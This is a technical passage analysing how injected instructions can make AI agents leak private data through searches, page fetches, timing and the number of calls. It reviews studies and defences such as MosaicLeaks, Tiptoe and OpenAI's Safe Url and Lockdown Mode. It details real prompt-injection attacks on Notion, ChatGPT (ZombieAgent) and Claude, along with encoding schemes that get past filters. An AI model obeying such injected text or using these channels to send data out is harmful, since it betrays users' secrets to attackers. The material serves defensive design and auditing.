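Halden could use this method for page fetches. It would count almost all of an address that the model composes, but only the choice among a page's links when the assistant copies an address from a page it has read. But whoever writes a page decides how many links it has, so each choice from a hostile page with 1,000 links can carry nearly 10 bits. The method offers little for searches or emails, which consist mostly of new text, and Borders and Prakash considered email a poor fit. They also could not measure encrypted traffic without decrypting it first. This is less of an obstacle for Halden, because the software that runs the assistant's calls can read them before encryption.

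### Timing, counts and failed calls

Timing accounted for 118 of the 262 bytes that Borders measured in the whole blog session. His method divides time into sixteenths of a second and counts the bits needed to state how many have passed since the last request. A gap of up to three seconds takes 6 bits, one of up to about 100 seconds takes 13, and one of up to about 50 minutes takes 20. Adding 6 bits of timing to a choice among 36 pages would more than double the capacity of each call, so a 128-bit key would need 12 calls instead of 25. A random delay of up to one second makes sixteen intervals indistinguishable, which removes log2(16) = 4 bits per request, though Borders puts the reduction at 5.

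A language model has much less control over its timing than a program written to leak. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how well a website's owner can infer an agent's private task from its visits when the agent sends no private text. Their test page offered four references, one of which matched what the agent was looking for, and the kind of signal that indicated the match varied between trials. A choice among four carries 2 bits in theory. When the signal was the reference the agent opened, the researchers identified the match in 93.8 percent of the trials that produced a signal. They did so in 73.5 percent when it was the number of requests, 67.9 percent when it was their order and 58.6 percent when it was their timing. Blind guessing would give 25 percent. By the standard formula for a channel that flips bits at random, the error rates they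 report for single bits leave roughly 1.5 of the 2 bits for the reference opened, 0.7 for the number of requests and 0.3 for their timing.

Those figures come from four agents on one test, and an attacker can repeat a noisy signal until it is clear. Even the reliable signal's accuracy fell as the number of options grew, to 50 percent with 16 references. The researchers then had their site present a series of increasingly narrow choices. Six or seven choices per query were enough to reconstruct most of the main concepts in users' questions, with a score of 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that combines completeness and accuracy.

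The number of calls can leak information even if every call is identical. Suppose Halden allows the assistant to fetch only one page, at most twenty times a session. The choice of page carries log2(1) = 0 bits, but the site's owner can count anywhere from 0 to 20 visits, which carries up to log2(21) ≈ 4.4 bits. If the assistant signals by fetching or not fetching at each of twenty agreed moments, it can send up to 20 bits. The calculation should therefore include "no call" as an option every time the assistant could have made one. It should also include failures. If Halden's software refuses a call, the site's owner may notice that an expected visit never came, and if his site returns an error, he can see whether the assistant tries again. How much the order and repetition of calls change the total depends on how Halden schedules them.

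Encryption does not hide the sizes and numbers of packets from someone watching the network, as Backes, Doychev and Köpf point out in *Preventing Side-Channel Leaks in Web Traffic*.

*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs agents, aims to limit such signals by releasing outside requests in fixed time windows, padding outputs to standard sizes and capping how much an agent may send. The paper treats complete elimination of the leftover channels as impossible and tries to shrink them until they are hard to exploit. Liang and colleagues tested a stricter remedy, in which the agent's software downloads a fixed number of pages without regard to the private task and the agent then chooses among the local copies. This cut their reconstruction score from 0.89 to 0.39.

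## Cleaning search queries, and keeping them from the search company

When Halden's assistant searches the web, the query passes through any systems in between before it reaches the search company. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) places its eavesdropper at the search provider, in a proxy or logging layer in front of it, or in a browser extension. Corrigan and strangers who plant instructions on web pages normally see none of the queries.

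Accidental leakage is the main risk with a search tool, because the search company has no obvious reason to tell Corrigan anything but keeps records that other people may get hold of. Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues (2023), in *Private Web Search with Tiptoe*, warn that a search company may lose its users' queries in a data breach or sell them. Halden cannot check who reads the records, so it has to decide what it is willing to put in them.

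### When a search tool also opens addresses

An outside attacker can receive data sent through a search tool if the tool accepts web addresses as well as queries. In September 2025 Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, released agents that could work through a company's files on their own. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) describes a demonstration by the security company CodeIntegrity, which hid instructions in a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report. When a user asked for a summary, the agent followed the instructions and collected client data. It then used the web search tool, which also accepted outside addresses, to send the data to a server that stood in for an attacker's.

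The design error in Notion's tool was to put a search and a page fetch under one name. An administrator who approved it as a search would have assessed it as the wrong class of tool.

Notion responded by improving its detection of hidden instructions and by asking users to approve any suspicious or model-generated link before an agent opens it. Administrators can also turn off web access or, according to Notion's help page, restrict which addresses agents can reach. Detection is the weakest of these measures, and approval depends on the user noticing what an address contains. Turning off web access closes the route but also removes search. Halden can keep search without leaving that route open by giving the assistant a search tool that sends text to one company and does not open addresses, with a separate tool for fetching pages.

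### Three queries that reveal a plan

Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to find a replacement for Corrigan. The assistant reads the contract and sends three queries, which the table shows alongside cleaned versions.

| Raw query | What it reveals alone | Cleaned version |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigan ductile iron valve housing specification | Somebody is interested in a Corrigan part | No query, because the specification is in the contract |
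| foundries for ductile iron valve housings with capacity from June | Somebody needs castings from June | ductile iron foundries pump and valve parts |
| how to tell a supplier you will not renew | Somebody is ending a contract | renewal terms in supply contracts |

The three raw queries come from one account within a few minutes, and together they show that the sender will leave Corrigan in June, though no single query does. If the account is in Halden's name, the search company also knows who the sender is. In the mosaic effect, several requests that are each harmless alone reveal a secret together. A filter that checks one query at a time can therefore pass all three.

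The cleaned queries omit the supplier's name, the date and the decision. They still show that Halden is looking at iron foundries, which may be enough for a reader who knows that Corrigan casts all of Halden's iron to guess the decision. The assistant also can't filter by capacity, so it has to read more results and work out later which foundries could start in June.

### How MosaicLeaks measures the effect

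Gurung and colleagues used 1,001 chains of questions about three fictional companies to test how much an agent's queries reveal. Each question after the first needs a detail from the previous answer, and most chains move between the company's private files and a fixed collection of web pages. In one example, an agent looks for the 2020 growth in online traffic at a company called Lee's Market, which was 15 percent according to its files. The agent then searches the web for something else connected with 15 percent. Someone who sees only the queries can guess that 15 percent was the answer to the earlier question.

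The researchers wanted chains that encourage an agent to leak but that it can solve without leaking. They had a model write trial searches for candidate questions and discarded any question whose searches never included the private detail. The leakage rates therefore come from questions selected to encourage leaks, and Halden's assistant might leak less often in routine work.

A language model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, plays the adversary. It receives the agent's web queries in order, but not the private files, the agent's reasoning or its final answer. The researchers measure three kinds of leak:

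- Intent leakage, when the adversary can work out which questions the agent is researching.
- Answer leakage, when the adversary can answer a specific question about the private files after someone puts that question to it.
- Full-information leakage, when the adversary states a true private fact without any such prompt.

A judge model compares the adversary's output with the chain's real questions and with a list of private facts. The headline measure, privacy leakage, is the share of chains in which at least one answer or claim fully or partly matches a private fact. It leaves out intent leakage, which matters for Halden because the secret there is a plan rather than a number in a file.

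The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 344 test chains about a company absent from the training chains. All figures are percentages.

| Version of the agent | Chains solved | Privacy leakage | Intent | Answer | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 48.7 | 34.0 | 51.1 | 18.7 | 11.7 |
| With a privacy prompt | 44.5 | 25.5 | 39.1 | 14.5 | 7.8 |
| Trained for the task alone | 59.3 | 51.8 | 63.5 | 28.5 | 17.1 |
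| Trained for task and privacy | 58.1 | 6.5 | 24.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| The same, with names seen in private files removed | 57.5 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| The same, with every named entity removed | 52.6 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The privacy prompt contained a warning that outsiders might see the model's web searches and an instruction not to leak private information through them. It mostly made the model search less often, which may be why the model also solved fewer chains, and it hardly changed the wording of the queries. The effect on other models varied widely. Leakage stayed at about 40 percent for StepFun-3.5-Flash but fell from 9.7 to 1.9 percent for Gemma4-31B, a larger open model. With the prompt, Gemma4-31B still solved 60.8 percent of the chains, so it beat the specially trained Qwen model on both leakage and chains solved without any special training. Halden might gain more by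 changing the model than by rewording its instructions, but it would have to test each candidate.

Training for the task alone made leakage worse. The trained model sent 7.4 web queries per chain, compared with 3.8 for the original, which gave the adversary more queries to analyze. A firm that tunes its agent only for better answers may therefore leak more without noticing.

### Training an agent to phrase its queries

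To train for privacy as well, Gurung and colleagues built a second model that estimates the probability P that a set of queries leaks something. During training, the agent loses reward for each new batch of queries w according to two costs:

direct cost = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

Here W is the new batch together with recent earlier ones, and the penalty is the larger of the two costs. Suppose the classifier assigns a probability of 0.3 to Halden's June query alone, 0.4 to the earlier queries, and 0.8 to all of them together. The direct cost is zero because 0.3 is below the threshold of 0.5. The mosaic cost is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the agent is penalized 0.3 for the query that raised the combined probability above the threshold.

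Leakage was 6.5 percent when the researchers trained with both penalties, 15.1 percent with the direct penalty alone, and 14.5 percent when they penalized only what the combination added. The share of chains solved was about the same in all three cases.

The trained agent revealed less in its web queries even though it searched more than the original model. It sent 5.1 queries per chain, but 16.8 percent of them named the company, down from 42.9 percent, and 5.3 percent contained a percentage, down from 17.3 percent. In one chain, the original model searched the web for the company's own cloud migration figures, while the trained model searched for migration trends in healthcare technology. Searching the web for facts that should be in the firm's own files is wasteful, and Halden can prevent it without any training by having the assistant look in the contract store first.

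The results were less clear with two other small models. Gemma-3-4B leaked in 0.7 percent of chains before training, but it hardly used the web and solved only 7.4 percent of them. Privacy training raised its success rate to 18.9 percent and its leakage rate to 3.7 percent. An agent can have a low leakage rate because it fails at its tasks, so an auditor needs both the leakage and success rates.

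### A stronger reader learns more

The researchers also had Opus 4.7, a larger model from Anthropic that had no part in the training, act as adversary and judge on 100 of the test chains. It found privacy leakage in 52.0 percent of chains for the original agent, 75.7 percent after task training and 14.3 percent after privacy training, compared with StepFun's 38.3, 49.7 and 7.3 percent on the same queries. The order of the three agents stayed the same, but the measured rates depend heavily on which model acts as adversary and judge.

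The gap was widest for intent. Opus 4.7 still worked out the privacy-trained agent's research questions in 75.7 percent of chains, compared with 19.0 percent for StepFun. The trained agent is a large improvement for a firm guarding a figure in its accounts, but in Halden's case the Opus result means that the queries would probably still reveal what the buyer is trying to do.

The experiment's rates are too high for ordinary use because the adversary sees every query from one task, in order, with nothing else mixed in. Gurung and colleagues treat this as a stress test. A real search company might see those queries mixed with others from the firm's many employees. The result is also less certain because the researchers trained only models of up to 7 billion parameters, on one design of agent, and the chains cover only three companies. Even Opus 4.7 scored leakage using a list of private facts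 that StepFun wrote, and nobody checked the leakage judgments against human ones. The list also gives every fact equal weight, but Halden cares far more about one plan than about its training budget.

### Removing names

The simplest cleaning method is to have software between the model and the network delete named entities, which include people, companies, places, dates and amounts, from each query. Gurung and colleagues tested two versions with spaCy, a free language-processing library. One removes only the company's name and the entities that the agent has already seen in private files. The other removes every entity it finds.

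The narrower filter cut leakage from 34.0 to 11.6 percent even without retraining the agent, which solved as many chains as before. Removing every entity cut leakage to 3.8 percent but lowered success from 48.7 to 42.5 percent, since searches often need a name or a date. For a firm that cannot train its own model, the narrower filter looks like the best option in the study.

The filter would delete "Corrigan" and "June" from Halden's queries but leave "ductile iron valve housing", which still points to the supplier.

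Tests on chatbot prompts point to the same gap, though a chatbot has to understand a long request and a search engine only has to find pages. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) tested various filters on 1,300 artificial prompts with known sensitive passages. A filter that recognized only fixed patterns, such as email addresses, missed every person's name. Adding entity recognition still left 12.3 percent of person names, 25.9 percent of organization names and 79.8 percent of employee numbers in the text.

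The hardest passages identified someone without naming them, for example by describing an executive through his wife's employer. After entity removal, 11.4 percent of these passages remained word for word, and 95.0 percent remained at least in part. The 95.0 percent figure overstates the danger because it counts any surviving fragment of four letters or more, but the 11.4 percent figure leaves out descriptions that still identify one person after losing a name.

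*PromptPET* (Yang, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) examined what a chatbot's provider could infer from prompts with the personal identifiers removed. A profiling program still inferred an average of 1.93 labels about the user's interests and circumstances from each prompt. A search company could do something similar with queries, though the study did not test search.

### Generalising and rewriting

Instead of deleting a detail, the software can replace it with a broader one, such as "iron castings" for "ductile iron valve housing". The protection depends on how many possibilities the broader phrase covers. Suppose a reader, like the rival foundry earlier, knows only that Halden will drop one of its 30 suppliers. If only Corrigan makes ductile iron valve housings, the specific query reveals its name, a leak of 4.91 bits. If 12 of the 30 suppliers make iron castings, the broader query only narrows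 the choice to those 12, a leak of log2(30/12) = 1.32 bits. Broader phrases also make the search results worse, because the assistant receives pages about every kind of iron casting.

It is hard to write a fixed rule for which details to blur, because the choice depends on the task. "Corrigan" is unnecessary in a search for other foundries, but a search for Corrigan's published terms is useless without it. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a peanut allergy, which a chatbot must know about to suggest snacks for a hike but not to write a program that renames files. Filters that go by type of information forward some details the task doesn't need and delete others that it does.

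Huang, Cao and Yang propose having a small model on the user's side of the boundary rewrite the request. It reads the full request, keeps only what the task needs, and sends the result to the outside model. A local model then combines the reply with the original request. In training, the rewriter scores −1 if any unnecessary sensitive detail survives. Otherwise its score rises with the share of necessary details it kept and falls if the text is too long. They report average usefulness up to 10.1 points higher than other methods that run on the user's device. These are again prompts to a chatbot, which can handle a vague request better than a search engine can.

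Agyemang and colleagues found much less benefit from rewriting. Their local model rephrased each prompt after entity removal, and a check rejected the result if fewer than 70 percent of the key technical terms survived. On passages that identified people indirectly, rephrasing lowered the combined leak rate only from 95.0 to 94.1 percent. Answering the simpler requests with a local model helped far more, lowering the rate to 46.8 percent without any cleaning. Adding entity removal and rephrasing for the remaining requests lowered it to 43.6 percent.

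For Halden, a local rewriter is useful mainly because it can check the whole session. If it keeps a list of earlier queries, it can detect that the third query would reveal too much when combined with the first two, which a name filter cannot do. But Halden would have to run and test another model, and each search would take longer.

### Decoy queries

Another approach hides the real query, unchanged, among false ones. TrackMeNot, a browser extension, sends made-up searches in the background so that the search company cannot easily tell which ones the person typed. Researchers have attacked such tools, and *Wally* (2024), a design for private search, cites both a case study of TrackMeNot and an attack called SimAttack. These tools are generally weak because the search company already holds the person's earlier queries, so it can score each new query by its similarity to the old ones and discard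 those that don't fit. A company with a month of Halden's searches could pick out random ones about football or recipes.

Decoys need to be searches that Halden might really make. The assistant could search for replacements for all 30 suppliers, so that the searches give a reader no reason to suspect Corrigan more than the others. That takes thirty times as many searches. The assistant must also repeat every follow-up question for the other 29 suppliers, because a reader will notice if only the castings search leads to questions about delivery. If the logs got out, all 30 suppliers would see signs that Halden was leaving them, which could do more harm than revealing the original secret.

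Yang and colleagues tested a related method on chatbot prompts. Their software leaves the true details in place, adds plausible false ones and filters the reply on the user's machine. By their measure, it gave 45.3 percent more privacy than removing or generalising details. But they considered one prompt at a time and excluded the case of a provider comparing a user's prompts over weeks, which a search company could do with an agent's queries.

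### Searching without showing the query

Cryptography can let a server answer a query that it cannot read. Henzinger and colleagues built Tiptoe, a search engine whose servers learn nothing about the words people search for, even if the operator controls every server and breaks the protocol's rules. Formally, for any two queries, no efficient program can tell from the messages which one the user sent.

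Tiptoe begins by turning every page into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It groups the pages by topic into clusters, and the user's software downloads the average embedding of each cluster in advance. A search then goes as follows:

1. The user's software turns the query into an embedding and finds the cluster with the closest average.
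2. It writes a long list with one block for each cluster, puts the query's numbers in the chosen block and zeros in all the others, and encrypts the whole list.
3. The servers multiply the encrypted list by the embeddings of all the pages. The encryption scheme allows this without decryption, and the result is a set of encrypted scores for the pages in the chosen cluster.
4. The software decrypts the scores, picks the best pages and fetches their addresses through another protocol that hides which ones it asked for.

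The servers have to compute over every page for each query, because skipping some would reveal which topics the user didn't want. One query over 360 million web pages took 2.7 seconds on 45 servers and used 145 core-seconds of computing. The query moved 56.9 MiB of data, about three quarters of it before the user had typed anything. A new user also has to download 333 MiB of model and cluster data.

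Tiptoe also gives worse search results. On MS MARCO, a standard set of questions with known best answers, it placed the best match at position 7.7 on average, while a modern search method without privacy placed it at 2.3. Tiptoe handles searches for ideas better than searches for exact strings such as phone numbers and addresses, so a buyer searching for part numbers would probably notice worse results.

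Cheaper schemes exist, but they reveal more. *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues, 2026) compares four schemes on the same hardware and data. Tiptoe cost 190 times as much per query as an unprotected search. Two others cost only 4 and 22 times as much as an unprotected search. They encrypt both the query and the documents, but the server can see which topic cluster each query goes to. With 8.8 million passages in about 2,970 clusters, a search that opens one cluster reveals up to log2(2,970) = 11.5 bits, and a server that can guess the embedding model can work out each cluster's topic. The benchmark covers a client that stores its own documents on another party's server. The cheaper schemes would therefore suit Halden if it rented space for a private index, but they don't give it private access to the public web.

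*Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search* (2026) lists another design, Panther, which works with a single server but takes 18 seconds and 284 MB to search 10 million items. The search company has to run any of these designs. *CYCLOSA* (2018) rejects cryptographic search for this reason, because it aims to let people keep using their favourite search engine.

Relays that hide who is asking cost much less to run, but the search company still sees the query. Henzinger and colleagues note that a query's content can identify its sender, and that similar queries can link one request to the next. Tiptoe does not hide when someone searches, how often they search, or which pages they open afterwards.

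### An index inside the boundary

Halden could also download pages in advance, index them on its own servers, and let the assistant search that index. No outsider would then see the query, as with the pre-indexed sources in OpenAI's Lockdown Mode.

The main losses are coverage and freshness. A search company has crawled a large part of the web, while Halden might hold a trade directory and the catalogues of a few hundred foundries. That could be enough to find a new casting supplier, but not to answer an unexpected question about customs rules. Halden's copy would also miss any foundries that opened or prices that changed since the last download.

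No study has directly measured that loss for agents' in-house indexes, but two results give a rough idea. On MS MARCO, Henzinger and colleagues report that the best match appeared at position 6.7 on average under tf-idf, a decades-old method that ranks pages by how often they contain the query's rarer words, and at 2.3 under the modern method. A firm with only a simple keyword index might therefore find the right page about four places lower. An agent that reads ten results would often still reach it, but one that reads only the top three would often miss it. This comparison assumes that the page is in the collection.

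The MosaicLeaks agents also searched a fixed collection of web pages rather than the live web, using keyword matching and embeddings. The privacy-trained model answered 66.3 percent of the web questions it had a fair chance at. That shows an agent can work from a stored collection, but the researchers had built the questions from pages in the collection, so it contained every answer. Halden could not be sure that a stored collection would contain the answers.

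Building the index can reveal the plan. If Halden downloads the catalogues of five iron foundries in the spring, their owners may notice the visits. Downloading a whole directory on a regular schedule, regardless of what the buyer is working on, reveals much less. Halden can also have the assistant search before it opens any private file, and fetch stored copies of pages instead of live ones.

### Why cleaning does not stop an attacker

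Most of these methods look for private information that a reader could recognize, so an attacker who controls the agent's wording can evade them by encoding the information. Suppose the attacker and the model share a list of 1,024 ordinary words, such as "pump", "steel" and "delivery", and each word stands for a different string of ten bits. Two short queries containing thirteen of these words can then carry a 128-bit key. The queries contain no names or numbers, so an entity filter would pass them unchanged, and a classifier trained on accidental leaks would treat them as odd searches about industrial supplies.

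Gurung and colleagues measured the 6.5 percent with an adversary who watches the queries but cannot influence them. They did not test an agent that is following an attacker's instructions, so the figure doesn't cover that case. Agyemang and colleagues rate entity removal as no defence against deliberately disguised information and rephrasing as a partial one.

Rewriting narrows the channel somewhat. If a separate model chooses the words, it may break a code that depends on them, for example by changing "delivery" to "shipping". But the rewriter has to keep the subject of the search or the results become useless, and the attacker can use the subject as the code. With 1,024 agreed subjects, each query still carries ten bits, so sending the key takes 13 queries instead of two, and sending a supplier's name still takes only one. The attacker may also be able to mislead the rewriter, because it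 is a language model that reads text written by the compromised agent.

The attacker can benefit from any of this only if he can read the queries, either because he runs the server behind the search tool or because the tool opens web addresses, as Notion's did. Checking who operates the search tool and making sure it only searches therefore protects Halden from him better than cleaning the text more thoroughly.

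An index on Halden's own servers keeps searches private even if the attacker controls their wording, because no outsider receives the words. Tiptoe's encryption also hides the words, provided that ordinary software outside the agent's control does the encrypting. But a hostile Tiptoe operator could still count the searches, and a prearranged pattern of searches and pauses would be enough to reveal which supplier Halden is dropping.

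## Narrowing web fetch

Halden's assistant cannot open addresses with its search tool, so it needs a separate tool to read suppliers' pages. Every fetch sends an address to a site's owner, so the rule for which addresses the tool may open largely determines how much private data an attacker can get out through it.

Vendors use four such rules. The loosest lets the tool open any address the user approves. A tighter one allows only addresses that the user or a search supplied. Tighter still is a rule that allows only addresses a crawler (a program that discovers pages by following links) has already found in public. The tightest allows only stored copies of pages, with no live request to the site. Each rule costs the user some pages, and four of the buyer's jobs show which:

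- Read the contract terms that Corrigan publishes on its website.
- Read a notice about spare capacity that a foundry put online this morning.
- Open a quotation that another foundry has sent as a private link, with a long code in the address.
- Search a trade directory for foundries that cast parts of a certain weight. The directory puts the search words in the address of its results page.

Some online forms work like the directory and put the answers in an address, so the same rules apply to them. Others send the answers separately, and a tool that only fetches pages cannot submit those.

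### Any address the user approves

Under the loosest rule, the software shows the buyer each address and waits for her to accept it. All four jobs work, but the assistant cannot run unattended, and she has to answer twenty dialogs for it to read twenty pages.

Nothing limits what the address contains, so the protection depends on the buyer spotting private data in it. An attacker can have the model encode "Corrigan" as a string of letters and digits, and ordinary sites often put similar strings in their addresses. The foundry's quotation link would look just as strange. OpenAI argues that frequent warnings train people to click through without thinking, which makes each further dialog less effective.

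*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight widely used coding agents, which write and run software for a programmer. One of them fetched any address without asking the user. By combining several flaws, the researchers got four of the eight to send arbitrary data from the user's machine without approval. They withheld the products' names because the vendors were still handling reports of the flaws.

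### Only addresses from the user or a search

Anthropic offers a web fetch tool to developers who build agents on its Claude models. The tool opens an address only if that address has already appeared in the conversation. As of June 2026, the address could come from the user's messages, the results of tools that run on the developer's side, or the results of earlier searches and fetches, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*. Addresses that Claude writes itself do not count, and neither do addresses in the output of Anthropic's own code-execution tools. If that output counted, Claude could write a short program that joins a private detail to an address, then fetch the new address.

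When Anthropic released its web fetch tool in September 2025, Willison judged that the ban on fetching URLs written by the model was the tool's most protective feature, because common attacks depend on the model putting private data in a URL.

Anthropic warns that some risk remains and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that is not sensitive. The warning applies to Halden's assistant, which reads strangers' pages with a secret in its context. Anthropic suggests that developers worried about data theft turn the tool off, restrict it to known sites, or cap the number of fetches, which is unlimited by default. The tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters. At six bits per character, 250 characters can still hold 1,500 bits, enough for eleven 128-bit keys, so the length limit would do little without the ban on composed addresses.

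The rule also allows addresses the user didn't type. Developers' software often pastes a document or an email into the same message as the user's request, and Willison pointed out that the tool then accepts any address in the pasted text. The tool also accepts any address in the results of the developer's own tools. Halden would run its email tool itself, so the assistant would be allowed to open every link in a stranger's email.

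Tools that return what the model gave them need a separate check. If the assistant can save a note and read it back, an address it composed may reappear as a tool result. Halden should test whether the fetch tool accepts such an address before relying on the rule.

The buyer's assistant can load Corrigan's terms because a search finds them. It can load this morning's notice if the search company has already found it or if she pastes the address, and the quotation if she pastes the link. It cannot search the directory, because it would have to write an address with new search words in it. For the same reason, it cannot reach the second page of a list by changing a number in the address. Anthropic's tool also cannot read pages built with JavaScript, a language for programs that run in the browser.

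### Two attacks that used prepared pages

In September 2025 ChatGPT had a similar restriction. Earlier attackers had supplied an address and told the model to add private data to the end, so OpenAI had limited ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it received them.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company, got around this. Babo wrote an email listing complete web addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. When the user later asked ChatGPT to do something with her Gmail account, the model read the email, followed its instructions and found private data. It then opened the addresses in the order that spelled out the data. The requests came from OpenAI's servers before the user saw any reply, so she had no chance to stop them.

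*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI continues*, a news report from January 2026, blames the design error on OpenAI's failure to restrict the addition of a single letter to an address. But according to Radware, ChatGPT added nothing, because the attacker had written every address in full. The restriction covered what the model did to an address, but not who had supplied it.

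Radware reported the flaw on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. Radware (2026) made the flaw public in January. ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user has given it in the chat, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI continues*.

Anthropic's rule failed in July 2026 because it let Claude follow links on pages it had already fetched. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, describes how Ayush Paul exploited this in the Claude chat application, which holds private details in its memories of past conversations. On a site he built, Paul asked Claude to spell out the user's name by following one link per letter, and the site generated new links at each step. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed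 the instructions only to visitors with the label "Claude-User", which Claude's fetch tool sends with its requests, so a person who checked the page would have seen nothing odd.

Anthropic paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the flaw internally. It fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links on pages it has fetched. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* says the fix prevents the attack "for now".

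An auditor could have found this gap by reading Anthropic's documentation, which had listed earlier fetch results as a permitted source of URLs since the tool's release, even though strangers write the pages the tool fetches. Paul demonstrated the flaw in the chat application, so developers who use the web fetch tool should test whether the fix applies to it too.

The repair blocks some legitimate uses. The assistant can open a foundry's home page, but it can no longer click through to the catalogue unless a search returns the catalogue's address.

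In both attacks the model sent a message without composing any address. It chose among pages that the attacker had prepared, and with 36 pages each fetch could carry up to 5.17 bits. Anthropic's repaired rule probably still allows a slower version of this. An attacker could publish pages that each turn up for a different search phrase, and the model could search for the right phrase and open the page it finds. Each letter would then take a search as well as a fetch.

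### Only addresses already seen in public

OpenAI's January 2026 post on links describes a rule that does not depend on the conversation. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public addresses and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to open an address on its own, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. If the address is there, ChatGPT loads the page. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link is not verified and may include information from her conversation. She can then copy the link, open it or leave it.

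The reasoning is that an address that was public before the conversation is much less likely to contain private information from it. For example, an address that ends in a newly encoded contract price will almost never be in the index.

A user can still supply an address. Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, believes that ChatGPT treats an address typed in a user's message as safe for that chat session.

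OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls the safeguard Safe Url. It also covers pages and bookmarks that the agent opens in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and the searches and page visits of Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that compiles reports from many sources. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of fail because training leads the model to refuse, and that Safe Url handles the cases in which the model is convinced. Refusal is not enough because some attacks do convince the model. The post reproduces one that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email disguised as a routine request about employee records. It worked in half of OpenAI's tests with one particular user request.

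The index rule would have stopped both attacks above as originally carried out, unless the crawler had already recorded the attackers' pages. Recording every page in Paul's design is impossible in practice, because a site that spells names by adding a letter at each step needs a separate page for every possible sequence. Eight letters would require 26^8, or about 209 billion, final pages. Radware's design needs far fewer. Babo had also prepared a separate set of addresses for each position in the text, so that letters could arrive out of order. With these, 36 × 8 = 288 pages are enough to spell any string of eight letters and digits, and many ordinary websites have more pages than that in an index.

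The buyer sees no warning when the assistant opens Corrigan's terms. This morning's notice triggers one unless the crawler has already visited it. The quotation link also triggers a warning, although the foundry wrote that address and learns little more from the visit than that somebody has read the quotation. A directory search with new words either triggers a warning or sends the assistant elsewhere. When a warning appears, the protection depends on the buyer's approval, which has the weaknesses described above. But she should see far fewer warnings than under the loosest rule, so she may read them more carefully.

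### What the index rule leaves open

OpenAI claims to guarantee only that the agent will not be "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". This wording doesn't cover data that leaves after the user accepts a warning or, on a strict reading, information conveyed by the agent's choice between two public addresses.

OpenAI concedes the second gap. According to Embrace The Red, the company's paper on the technical details, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, highlights the trick of using one address for each letter, which Rehberger had described in 2023. He notes that a larger website or blog probably has 36 indexed pages already, and that an attacker could go much further and teach the model a code with thousands of addresses.

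To learn Halden's secret, an attacker needs only thirty indexed pages, one for each supplier. He could use any thirty articles already on his site and have the injected text assign a supplier to each, so he would not have to build anything suspicious.

Rehberger calls the rule a significant improvement that makes attacks more complex, though "not a silver bullet", and he suggests also limiting repeat visits to the same address. This would make his own version of the trick harder, but Radware's version needed few or no repeats because it gave each position its own addresses.

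He worries more that OpenAI's developers will not apply the rule everywhere. ChatGPT's apps for Mac and iPhone still lacked an earlier form of the check after OpenAI had introduced it elsewhere. PromptArmor describes a similar gap in OpenAI's developer platform. An application caught a malicious reply with private data in an image address and did not display it, but the platform still logged the reply. The log viewer displayed images, so opening the log to investigate could load the image and send the data. Showing logged replies as plain text removes the problem but makes the log harder to read.

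An auditor should list every place where a product loads an address that a model wrote, including previews, images and internal review screens, and check the rule in each place.

### Only stored copies

Under the rules so far, the site's owner can still see a visit. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode prevents the visit by limiting browsing to copies of pages that OpenAI has already cached. OpenAI says that in this mode "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network." The attacker's site therefore receives nothing, whichever page the model chooses and however the injected text encodes the data.

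This works only if the software doesn't fetch a page when it finds it missing from the store, because the request would reveal the choice. A crawler would also reveal it if a user's question prompted it to visit a site soon afterwards, so the store needs a fixed collection schedule, as Halden's own search index does.

Many fetch tools keep copies of pages for a different reason. Anthropic's tool, for example, caches them to save time and avoid repeated requests, and Anthropic says this may change. The first visit to a page still has to reach the site, and later versions of the tool let customers skip the cache. A cache of this kind may hide a second visit from the site's owner, but auditors should not count on it for confinement.

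Restricting an agent to stored copies reduces its usefulness more than any other rule. OpenAI warns that search results in Lockdown Mode may be limited, unavailable or stale. ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary replies or retrieve them from the web, and it cannot download files for analysis, though it can still work on files the user uploads. Lockdown Mode also switches off Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks in a browser. OpenAI introduced the setting for organizations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts starting in June. Personal users can turn it off for a single chat, which limits the inconvenience but makes the protection depend on their leaving it on.

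Of the buyer's jobs, only the one that needs Corrigan's terms is likely to work, because the terms are probably old enough to be in the store. She would have to download the quotation herself and upload it, and run the directory search in her own browser. The table compares the four rules. Its last column assumes that the attacker owns a website and the model follows his instructions.

| Rule | This morning's notice | Private quotation link | Directory search | What the attacker can learn from fetches |
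|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any address the user approves | Loads | Loads | Works | Whatever fits in an address that she approves |
| Addresses from the user or a search | Loads if pasted or found by a search | Loads if pasted | Fails | Which of his pages the agent opens |
| Addresses already in a public index | Warning, unless already crawled | Warning, unless pasted | Warning for new search words | Which of his indexed pages the agent opens |
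| Stored copies only | Missing until the next collection | Missing | Fails | Nothing |

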